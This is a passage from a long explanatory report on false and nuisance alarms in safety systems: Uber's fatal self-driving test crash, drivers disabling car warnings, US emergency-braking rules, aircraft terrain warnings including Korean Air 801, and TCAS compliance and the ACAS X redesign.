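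Uber's own system classed a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". If the danger remained after that second, the car braked only if the permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

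The other system was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car's brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. False alarms therefore explain the one-second delay but not why Volvo's system was off.

| Time before impact | Speed | What Uber's system did |
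|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | about 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and placed her outside the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | Predicted a collision and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | 39 mph | Handed over control as the operator began to steer |

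The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification. Because it reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. A correct prediction in the first two or three seconds would have left time for ordinary braking.

The delay itself probably made less difference. If the car had braked at Uber's full limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it predicted the collision, it would have been going about 17 mph at impact instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been going about 35 mph.

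Volvo's braking system might have prevented Herzberg's death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and the system braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the real chance of avoiding her was probably lower.

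The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The board described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. In alarm terms, this is relying too much on the absence of a warning. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for rarely checking on its operators, and noted that the company had removed the second person from each car.

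Uber relied on the operator as a second check, much as London's fire brigade relies on a human caller. But when the software detected an emergency and delayed its response so that she could act, the car sounded no alert, and she had to notice the emergency herself.

Uber did have reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Between September 2016 and the crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of these followed needless braking. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to let the cars brake as hard as permitted to soften a collision. It also made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own software was driving. Uber had treated the absence of Volvo's system as unavoidable, but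 its engineers were able to make the two systems work together.

### Which warnings drivers switch off

A lane-departure warning sounds when the car crosses a lane marking without its turn signal on, so a driver who moves over to give a cyclist more room gets a nuisance alarm. Forward collision warnings are rarer, and a larger share of them concern something the driver would want to know.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, checked the settings of cars brought to dealers for service rather than relying on owners' memories. In a group of Hondas, about a third had lane-departure warning on, while all but one had forward collision warning on. A general dislike of warnings can't explain this difference, because the same owners kept one warning and rejected the other. In a larger count of nearly 1,000 cars from nine manufacturers, 93% had front crash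 prevention on, compared with 51% for lane systems.

Whether drivers leave a warning on also depends on its design. In a large field test of General Motors cars, drivers kept lane warnings off about half the time, but those whose seats vibrated used them more than those who heard a beep. By 2023 the institute found lane systems on in almost nine out of ten cars. Many newer systems gently steer the car back into its lane instead of beeping, which may annoy drivers less. Some also turn themselves back on at every start, and drivers may give up turning them off.

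Speed warnings are harder to study this way. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include speed assistance, which typically beeps, vibrates or eases off the accelerator when the car exceeds the limit it has read from signs or a map. It can misread a sign on a side road and warn a driver who is within the limit. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start, so a researcher who inspects a parked car can't tell whether its owner switches the warning off on every trip.

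### The car that would not start

American drivers once bypassed a safety system on a much larger scale, and Congress then took their side. Most new cars for the 1974 model year had an *ignition interlock*, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A sensor in the seat detected a passenger by weight, so a heavy bag of groceries or a dog could stop the car from starting. Drivers also had to fasten their belts just to move the car a few metres.

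Owners buckled the belts permanently and sat on them, or had the wiring disconnected. In October 1974, about a year after the first cars with interlocks went on sale, Congress barred the regulator from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to meet safety standards. Congress also limited the seat-belt buzzer to eight seconds after the driver turned the key, a restriction that lasted until 2012.

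The interlock nevertheless worked better than its reputation suggests. When researchers watched drivers in traffic, about six in ten in interlock cars were wearing a belt, roughly twice the share in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. About four in ten had found a way around the interlock. The comparison overstates the effect a little if people who liked belts bought newer cars, but it is hard to explain a doubling that way. Owners who bypassed the interlock weakened its effect, but it disappeared from new cars only after annoyed voters got the law changed.

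### What the US braking rule tests

The current US rule on emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, also leaves drivers little choice. Carmakers may not fit a control that lowers the system's performance below the required level, except in police vehicles. The system may turn off when the driver selects low-range four-wheel drive or a towing mode, or uses another function that interferes with it, but in most cases it must return to its normal setting at the next start. A driver could select the towing mode with no trailer attached, if the manufacturer has set that mode to turn the system off. Covering a sensor would also work, but the car must detect the obstruction and display a warning.

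False braking matters more because drivers can't easily turn the system off. The rule includes two tests for it, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if it automatically adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking, which would slow it by about 5.5 mph each second. By this measure, a Tesla losing 15 mph over two seconds would have failed, since its average deceleration would be about 0.34 g. Testers can also run both trials with adaptive cruise control on.

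The tests include two known causes of false braking, a plate in the road and parked cars on either side, but they leave out the ones that owners and lorry drivers describe most vividly. Testers drive on a straight road and may not drive under bridges or overhead signs, in rain or fog, or towards a low sun. There is also no limit on how often a car may brake falsely in ordinary use. A system could pass both tests every time and still brake falsely at a bridge.

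The requirements for braking at real hazards are far more extensive than those for preventing false braking. A car has to avoid a stationary car at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) without any help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h (62 mph) if the driver brakes but not hard enough. It also has to avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. A carmaker facing these tests gains more than it loses from a low braking threshold, as long as the car ignores the steel plate and the gap between two cars in the false-braking tests.

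Carmakers make a version of this argument. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule soon after it was issued in May 2024. The agency made only small changes, and the group sued in January 2025. Its president, John Bozzella, says that without major changes the rule will make cars unpredictable and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The companies would also save money if the rule were weaker. NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would cost $354 million, save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries.

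On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line presented the extension as settled. The evidence NHTSA cited mostly concerns missed hazards. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. NHTSA has also asked for data on the dangers of unexpected braking and might reconsider parts of the rule in response, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

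Carmakers had already fitted emergency braking to nearly all their new cars before any rule required it, so drivers will still have the technology if the delay becomes final. But carmakers will keep choosing the balance between missed hazards and false braking for two more years. That could mean fewer needless stops but also fewer prevented crashes, and NHTSA's figures do not show which effect would be larger.

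Europe relies more on ratings to discourage annoying systems. Euro NCAP, which awards new cars safety stars, revised its tests for 2026 to give more weight to how driver assistance behaves on public roads, including whether steering corrections feel smooth or intrusive. The ratings are not legally binding, but the stars help sell cars, and driving on public roads can expose nuisance warnings that a test track would miss.

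### Robotaxis that drive less cautiously

A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator when it is too cautious, so its operator has to fix that in the software. In late 2025 a manager at Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had made its cars "confidently assertive" because very passive driving held up other traffic. Passengers and reporters noticed quicker starts and bolder lane changes.

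That December, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Each request was reasonable by itself, but Waymo had designed the check for a time when only a few cars would need it. So many cars asked at once that the replies were delayed, and cars waited in junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

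## How have false terrain warnings affected pilots and controllers?

False warnings made pilots distrust the first cockpit systems that warned of high ground. They also led the US aviation authority to silence a similar system for air traffic controllers on Guam. Two and a half years later, an airliner hit a hill there, killing 228 people. Terrain maps and satellite positioning have since removed many of the false warnings, and airliners now rarely fly into the ground. The evidence that pilots ignore true warnings because of earlier false ones is weaker than the most quoted figure suggests.

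### What the first systems could measure

Investigators call a crash *controlled flight into terrain* when a working aircraft, under its crew's control, hits ground or water that the crew did not know was close. In 1974, the US began requiring large airliners to carry a *ground proximity warning system* to prevent these crashes. The system used the aircraft's rate of descent and the position of its wheels and flaps, but its only information about the terrain came from a radio altimeter, which sends radio waves straight down and times the echo.

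Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 250 knots, 1,500 feet above a plain, and reaches a hill that rises one foot for every ten feet of distance. Its height above the ground falls by about 42 feet a second. If the hill stops rising at 1,000 feet, the aircraft clears it by 500 feet, but if the slope continues to 3,000 feet, the aircraft hits it. The altimeter readings are identical in both cases until the ground below reaches 1,000 feet, so a system that uses them to warn about the higher hill before then will also warn about the lower one.

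A steep slope causes the opposite error. The altimeter shows a steady 1,500 feet until the aircraft crosses the foot of the slope. If the ground rises at 45 degrees, the aircraft hits it about three and a half seconds later.

The first generation of ground proximity warning systems gave frequent false and nuisance warnings, which caused pilots to distrust the systems when the danger was real, according to guidance from the airlines' trade association, IATA (*Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)*, 2019).

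Every normal landing brings the aircraft close to the ground, so engineers made the terrain warnings less sensitive once the crew had set the wheels and flaps for landing. Designers of collision avoidance systems similarly inhibit some instructions at low altitude. This prevents a nuisance warning on every flight but weakens the protection near the runway, where many crashes happen. IATA's *CFIT* (2016), a study of nine crashes, includes one in which an airliner came down in the sea beside an airport in heavy rain and all 108 people aboard survived. The airliner had a newer warning system, but its path never met the conditions for a terrain warning.

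### How crews responded to the early warnings

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) reviewed fatal crashes of passenger aircraft between 1976 and early 1982. It studied in detail 17 crashes into high ground by turboprops and jets that should have had a warning system under international standards or recommendations. Nine of the 17 aircraft had no warning system, and two more had one that the airline had disabled so that the aircraft would match others in its fleet. The regulator judged that a working system could have prevented nine of those 11 crashes if the crew had responded correctly.

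Four of the 17 aircraft were known to have a working system, and the regulator had enough information to judge three of the crews. One responded promptly and correctly, but had only six seconds. Another had 27 seconds and added power, but turned without climbing. The warning stopped over a valley, and the aircraft hit the ground soon afterwards. The third crew had 13 seconds and stopped descending, but flew level until a wing clipped a mountaintop. All three crews reacted, so disbelief does not obviously explain any of these crashes.

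In the review's clearest case of a silenced warning, the system correctly warned a crew on approach to land that the aircraft was descending too fast. The crew inhibited the warning because of a misunderstanding between them. The captain had misread the altimeter and thought there was time to recover and still land. The regulator did not link this to earlier false warnings, but it cautioned that at airfields where nuisance warnings were hard to avoid, a crew might one day dismiss a genuine one.

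In one of the nine crashes that IATA studied, investigators thought the captain might have heard warnings on the same approach before, while flying it in clear weather. Other pilots told them that nobody could fly that approach without setting off the system. If the captain had learned to expect a warning on that particular approach, a low average rate of false warnings would not have prevented it.

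### What a terrain map added

In 1996, Honeywell introduced an *enhanced ground proximity warning system*. It stores a map of the world's terrain, along with known obstacles at least 100 feet high and most longer runways. The system uses the aircraft's position, ideally from GPS, to calculate whether the terrain ahead rises into the space the aircraft needs. It gives a caution first, then a warning to pull up. In the earlier example, it could look up the hill's height before the aircraft reached the slope, so it could give no alert for the hill and warn early about the mountain. This improves sensitivity in the signal detection sense, because it reduces both false alarms and misses.

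Honeywell analysed records from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012 and found that 98% of the warnings for ground rising too quickly came from aircraft with older software, no GPS or no GPS-based altitude calculation. IATA published the analysis but did not check it.

The map also created new false alerts. In Honeywell's analysis, the causes of the alerts from the new look-ahead and runway functions were:

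| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| The destination runway was missing from the database | 44% |
| Errors in the position from the aircraft's navigation computer | 13% |
| Pilots flying close to terrain that they could see | 12% |
| Altitude settings used in some countries, on aircraft without GPS-based altitude | 9% |
| Terrain data too coarse | 7% |
| Other errors in databases, GPS or altimeters, and unclassified causes | 13% |
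| Descending too early or flying towards terrain or an obstacle | 2% |

If a runway is missing from the database, a normal landing there looks like a descent into open country. By this count, only about 1 alert in 50 came from the danger the system was built to detect, or about 1 in 7 counting pilots flying close to terrain in clear weather.

Even so, crashes into terrain became much rarer. NBAA (2026), the US trade association for business aviation, credits terrain warning systems with a 98% fall in such crashes among airlines over two decades. IATA counted eight among commercial aircraft in 2008 and one in 2017. Better landing aids and training probably explain part of the fall. But Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who developed the systems, pointed out in FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* that the risk had fallen where the equipment was compulsory and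 had stagnated in much of the rest of the world. Those regions also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests that the systems helped but doesn't show how much.

### How many warnings are false, and can they be fixed?

The UK regulator estimated that UK crews could expect about 26 terrain alerts per million flights, with false alerts seven times as common as genuine ones, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. If the 26 include both kinds, about 23 would be false and 3 genuine. The regulator feared that crews would react more slowly to a real alert and use up the safety margin.

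Bateman did not dispute the rate. Honeywell's own data from 500,000 flights in 2005 suggested that it could be as high as 60 per million. But he said the problem was largely fixable, because database errors typically caused about two-thirds of unwanted warnings and Honeywell sent out free corrections three times a year. If airlines had eliminated those warnings, about 8 false alerts per million flights would have remained, and the share of alerts that were genuine would have risen from 1 in 8 to about 3 in 10.

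Honeywell offered a free software upgrade that reduced false alarms caused by GPS errors. It also extended protection closer to the runway, from one nautical mile away to a quarter of a mile. A Mexicana airliner without the upgrade hit power lines 0.6 miles from a runway at Zacatecas, Mexico, and its crew got no alert.

The later figures suggest that offering free database updates is not enough. Runways missing from the database still caused 44% of look-ahead alerts over the whole period to 2012, and IATA says this was often because airlines had not installed the latest version. The pilots who hear the false warnings usually can't install it themselves.

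The low rate of alerts also complicates the regulator's fear. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 30 years has about a 1 in 3 chance of ever getting an alert at the UK rate, and about 3 in 5 at Honeywell's higher rate. Most airline pilots therefore could not learn to ignore these alerts through repetition, as laboratory volunteers did, though they could pick up a poor opinion of the system from colleagues. Pilots who often fly near mountains or to a badly mapped airport get far more alerts. In a 2016 study, IATA expected such pilots to switch the system off or ignore it.

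On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak in cloud, killing all 45 people aboard. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the terrain system sounded 38 seconds before impact, and the captain inhibited it because he assumed that its database was at fault. Simulator tests indicated that a climb begun up to 24 seconds after the first warning might have cleared the mountain. The captain's assumption was reasonable given the odds, since database faults caused most look-ahead alerts in Honeywell's records, but climbing would have wasted only a minute or so if he had been right.

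IATA's advice follows the same reasoning and gives pilots time to check an alert only when they can see the ground. At night or in cloud, they should climb at once without stopping to work out whether the alert is true. In daylight and clear weather, they should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe.

Honeywell and the aircraft makers have also worked on a system that would automatically steer an aircraft away from terrain. Bateman told the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) that pilots would accept it only if false activations were extremely rare. The planned system would activate only long after the ordinary warnings had begun, giving the crew time to act first.

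### Where the 47% figure comes from

Pilots are often said to respond inadequately to 47% of terrain warnings. The figure comes from the IATA report on accidents between 2008 and 2017, and it does not describe warnings in general. Researchers collected 51 accidents and incidents whose reports mentioned a terrain warning system, and sorted them by what happened:

| What happened | Events | Share |
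|---|---|---|
| Pilots responded properly | about 20 | 39% |
| Pilots responded too late or with the wrong manoeuvre | 24 | 47% |
| The system gave no warning | 3 | 6% |
| The aircraft had no system, or not the latest type | 4 | 8% |

A crew that climbs promptly after a warning usually lands safely, so it is unlikely to appear in an accident report. The sample therefore heavily overrepresents failures and can't show how often crews mishandle warnings. Even if crews mishandled only 1 warning in 100, those cases could account for nearly half of the accidents.

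The 24 cases also involved factors other than disbelief. Some airlines had unclear procedures, and one pilot tried to respond but struggled to control the aircraft, perhaps because of the wind. IATA describes one case in which the crew ignored an alert they should have treated as genuine. The best evidence of distrust comes from one of the three systems that gave no warning. It had been disabled, and investigators found that some pilots, including the one in the accident, used to pull its circuit breaker to stop nuisance warnings.

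Honeywell's flight records have the opposite bias, because Honeywell timed only the alerts that pilots responded to. Flight Safety Foundation's *À la Mode* reports that these pilots most often responded within two seconds, whatever the type of alert. Neither source gives the share of true warnings that pilots disregard.

In March 2026, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) launched a survey on why business pilots do not respond to terrain warnings in time. Its announcement says that 38 business jets and other turbine aeroplanes were in terrain accidents from 2017 to 2025, which killed 114 people. Richard Meikle, who leads the association's working group on these accidents, described response rates in industry data as "generally quite poor" and said that they hardly differed between day and night, clear weather and cloud, or mountains and flat land.

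Meikle suggested, as ideas for the survey to test, that some crews think they have more time than they do and that others do not believe the warning. If nuisance warnings were the main cause of poor responses, pilots should respond worst in clear weather over mountains, where such warnings are most common. Meikle's account does not fit that pattern, although he gave no figures.

### Korean Air 801

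Controllers have their own terrain warning, the *minimum safe altitude warning*, which the FAA has built into its radar computers since 1977. It compares each aircraft's reported altitude with the lowest safe altitude for that place, and alerts the controller if the aircraft is below it or soon will be. The controller then has to tell the pilots.

In 1990, the FAA installed a terrain warning system on Guam that covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In 1993, FAA technicians developed software that inhibited all alerts within 54 miles, as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alerts. After the change took effect in February 1995, the system covered only a ring one mile wide, about 4% of the original area, and none of the island. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) reports that the FAA could not tell investigators the specific reasons for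 the change.

FAA evaluators noticed the inhibit in July 1995 but listed it only for information, which required no follow-up. New software in April 1996 kept it, and the next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

In the early hours of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul approached Guam in rain with 254 people aboard. The *glideslope*, a radio signal that guides pilots down to the runway, had been out of service for a month, so the captain had to descend in steps. He had to stay above 2,000 feet until he passed a marker short of a radio beacon on a hill, and above 1,440 feet until he passed the beacon. He descended below both limits too early. Forty seconds before impact, he was still asking whether the glideslope was working. The aircraft hit Nimitz Hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 people.

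The altitude warning would have sounded and appeared on the approach controller's screen about 64 seconds before impact, according to NTSB findings published by the FAA. By then, the controller had told the crew to contact the airport tower and could no longer speak to them directly. The NTSB judged that 64 seconds was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower controller to radio the crew, and the crew to climb.

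The radio and telephone records show that the warning would have left little time to act. It would have come at about 1:41:22, during the approach controller's telephone call to Oakland, which ended eight seconds later. A second radar system, which the FAA had not inhibited, displayed a silent warning only six seconds before the crash.

The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the captain did not brief and fly the approach properly, and the first officer and flight engineer did not monitor and challenge him. The captain was tired, and Korean Air had trained its crews poorly for this kind of approach. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2000) added that he had expected to land by sight, partly because a company video about Guam had encouraged crews to expect good visibility. He did not react properly when the cockpit's own warning system called out the aircraft's height, or when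 the first officer called for him to abandon the landing.

The approach controller also did not watch the flight on radar after the handover, though he was still responsible for doing so, and he had not told the crew or the tower about a rain shower on the approach path. The NTSB thought that following procedures might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It listed the FAA's inhibit and its failure to manage the warning system as contributing causes.

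The FAA restored the full system 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted the software to reduce false alerts. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have had roughly 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash, so the NTSB's conclusion depends on the controller still taking an alarm seriously that night, had the inhibit not blocked it. That is plausible because alarms would have averaged fewer than one an hour, traffic that night was light to moderate, and he could have checked the aircraft's altitude on his screen in a few seconds.

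## How have nuisance alerts shaped aircraft collision avoidance?

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. In US monitoring data, most of its alerts came while the two aircraft were passing each other legally and safely. To limit nuisance alerts, its designers disabled these instructions near the ground. In January 2025, an airliner collided with an army helicopter near Washington at a height where the instructions were disabled. A standard for a successor that alerts less often has existed since 2018, but no airline uses the new system yet.

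### How the present system alerts

Large airliners must carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. According to the NTSB's final report on the Washington accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the FAA issued the US requirement in 1989, after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The software calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before its reply, and uses that to work out the time to closest approach.

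If the other aircraft will soon be close both horizontally and vertically, TCAS gives a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, Traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. If the threat persists, a resolution advisory follows. At low altitude the traffic advisory comes about 25 seconds before closest approach and the resolution advisory about 15 seconds before. At cruising height they come about 48 and 35 seconds before. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

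A traffic advisory helps the crew to spot the other aircraft and prepare. According to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2017), a safety newsletter, they must not manoeuvre because of it alone, since this might create a new conflict. But they must follow a resolution advisory at once unless it would endanger the aircraft. The standard assumption is that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds.

### Why normal traffic sets it off

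In the United States, an airliner on an instrument flight plan can legally pass a light aircraft that is flying by sight with 500 feet of vertical separation. Below 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts when it projects that two aircraft will pass close together horizontally and less than 600 feet apart vertically. Two level aircraft 500 feet apart can therefore set it off even though both are at their correct altitudes.

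Aircraft on instrument flight plans normally pass at least 1,000 feet apart, but a fast climb can still trigger an advisory. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute to its assigned height of 9,000 feet, and another is flying level at 10,000 feet. When the climbing aircraft reaches 8,200 feet, it is 25 seconds from passing beneath the other. TCAS has no information about the crew's plan to level off at 9,000 feet, so it projects a continued climb to 9,450 feet and issues an alert because the gap would be only 550 feet.

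In *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, Olszta and Olson (2011) analysed 36,689 resolution advisories that radars recorded around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and southern California in 2008 and 2009. About 66% came from encounters with 500 feet of vertical separation and about 7% from encounters with 1,000 feet, so nearly three-quarters probably arose from normal procedures.

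A later study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, sorted alerts from a larger US monitoring programme by the kind of operation:

| What the aircraft were doing | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Passing with 500 feet of vertical separation, by sight | 51% |
| Flying in an airport's traffic pattern | 15% |
| Approaching parallel runways | 12% |
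| Passing with 1,000 feet of vertical separation, under control | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

More than 80% of the alerts therefore came from normal operations, and some of the rest will also have been harmless.

The burden on pilots is smaller than these shares suggest, because many advisories require very little of the crew. About 40% to 45% of resolution advisories only require the crew to keep doing what they are doing, another 20% or so require a slower climb or descent, and roughly 35% require the crew to climb or descend. Olszta and Olson found that 80% to 85% of the advisories in encounters with legal separation were of the two milder kinds. So about 11% to 15% of all resolution advisories required a climb or descent during a legal pass, which is very roughly a third of all the advisories that required one.

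The designers chose the 600-foot threshold knowing that it would produce mild advisories for aircraft 500 feet apart vertically. They wanted the crew to be told in advance not to change height, because there would be little time to react if one of two level aircraft suddenly climbed. Olszta and Olson concluded that TCAS was mostly working as intended. The International Civil Aviation Organization nevertheless calls an advisory "unnecessary" if there was no risk of collision.

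Some fixes reduce nuisance alerts without changing the alert threshold. Airbus developed a function that slows the last part of a climb or descent after a traffic advisory, which prevents many alerts at 1,000 feet. For the same reason, the controllers' international federation advises controllers not to make pilots hold their vertical speed all the way to an assigned height unless necessary, according to FlightGlobal.

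### How often pilots follow the advisories

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, used radar recordings to check what crews did after a resolution advisory. In *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, from a year of traffic in the busiest part of European airspace.

Each response to an advisory was judged in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory called for. Method B also allows for the five-second reaction time and for how fast an airliner can change its vertical speed.

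| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Flown correctly after 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| Flown correctly after 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Flown in the opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |

The last row, from the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, shows how much the result depends on the method. If TCAS issues a climb command to an airliner descending at 1,500 feet a minute, a pilot who reacts after five seconds and pulls up at the standard rate will still be descending slightly eight seconds after the command. Method A can count that correct response as flying the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, and IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use Method B.

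Even by Method B, crews flew only a little over half of the advisories correctly. At eight seconds, another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak, and in the remaining 14% or so the crew did nothing, did the opposite or overreacted. Crews did worst on orders to climb or descend, never flying more than 33% of them correctly by either method, however long the researchers waited. When the required change of height did happen, the aircraft passed farther apart.

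Some aircraft fly with resolution advisories switched off. Pilots can set TCAS to give only traffic advisories, a mode meant for certain failures, such as the loss of an engine. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) over 14 days used this mode for at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet. On another 1,715 flights (1.4%), TCAS was not operating. Rules let airlines fly with a broken unit for a limited time, usually up to ten days in Europe.

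### How far nuisance alerts explain this

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why crews failed to comply. They think most of the flights without resolution advisories resulted from crews selecting the wrong mode by mistake, and some from technical faults. They left out lower altitudes because pilots sometimes switch the advisories off during parallel approaches to avoid unwanted ones. The 0.6% therefore excludes the altitudes where crews are most likely to bypass the system because of nuisance alerts, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

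The best evidence on motives is Eurocontrol's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* of 2017, which included a survey of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries. It estimated that crews did not follow about 11% of resolution advisories. Pilots who had failed to follow one gave 131 reasons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| They could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it | 45.0% |
| The advisory ended before they could respond | 15.2% |
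| They were close to the ground | 10.7% |
| They did not trust the system | 4.6% |
| They were on parallel approaches or near closely spaced runways | 4.6% |
| The controller had given a conflicting instruction | 3.8% |
| Other reasons | 16% |

Open distrust accounts for about 1 in 20 failures to follow an advisory. But a pilot who sees the other aircraft and carries on has usually judged the advisory unnecessary, and earlier needless advisories may have made that judgement easier. If nuisance alerts caused every failure involving visual contact or a parallel approach, they would explain up to 54% of failures. The true share is probably well between these limits, because a pilot can overrule an advisory after seeing the other aircraft without ever having had a false one.

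Two other findings suggest that nuisance alerts are not the only reason crews fly advisories incorrectly. In the US, the largest source of needless advisories is aircraft passing 500 feet apart by sight. This is rare elsewhere, yet European crews still flew only about half of their advisories correctly. Advisories in Europe, like terrain alerts, are also too rare for most pilots to learn from repetition. The radar data contained 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

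Lack of practice may matter as much as distrust. In the survey, 58.5% of the pilots who had failed to follow an advisory said their simulator instructors warned them before the exercise, compared with 46.2% of those who had followed theirs. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a pilot who has never been surprised in training could well respond late or weakly in flight. That would fit the many weak responses in the radar data, which distrust explains less well.

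Checking an advisory by eye can also be unsafe. The pilots' international federation warns in FlightGlobal's report that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the display. In the chemical plant experiments described earlier, people who could check each alarm made better decisions, but their check was always right, unlike a pilot's visual check.

### How ACAS X weighs a collision against an alert

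TCAS uses a large set of hand-written rules, which are hard to change. Its last revision made a few changes and took nearly six years. In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a replacement, *ACAS X*, whose designers specify what they want to avoid and let a computer work out when to alert.

They describe an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of decisions made in steps when the outcome of each step is uncertain. It has four parts:

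- the states, such as the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any advisory already on display
- the actions, which are to stay silent or to issue one of the advisories
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another a moment later, which allows for pilots who respond slowly or aircraft that turn unexpectedly
- the cost of each action and of each bad outcome.

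The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each state s and action a, it calculates the expected total cost J:

J(s, a) = cost of a in s + average over the next states s′ of the lowest J available in s′

ACAS X uses a table of expected costs computed before flight. In flight, it estimates the state of the encounter once a second, looks up that state in the table and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Because its position measurements are uncertain, it uses a set of possible states weighted by likelihood instead of a single estimate.

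As an invented example of how penalties lead to a decision, suppose a near collision has a penalty of 10,000 units, an order to climb has a penalty of 100 and an order to level off has a penalty of 10.

| Action | Chance of a near collision | Expected collision cost | Cost of the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3% | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Order to level off | 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
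| Order to climb | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 110 |

Levelling off has the lowest total, even though climbing is slightly safer. If the chance of a near collision with no alert were only 0.05%, not alerting would total 5 units and be the best choice. The calculation also covers waiting a second and deciding again. Since most encounters resolve themselves, waiting often has a lower total until the danger becomes clearer, and ACAS X generally alerts later than TCAS.

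ACAS X accounts for the harm of a needless alert, but its model covers one encounter at a time, so it can't directly represent a crew that follows fewer advisories because of needless ones on earlier flights. The designers had to choose the penalties for alerts by judging the results.

### Tuning it to alert less

Holland and colleagues describe how they did this over fifteen months and nine versions. They tested safety on millions of simulated encounters drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic. To count nuisance alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from the monitoring programme.

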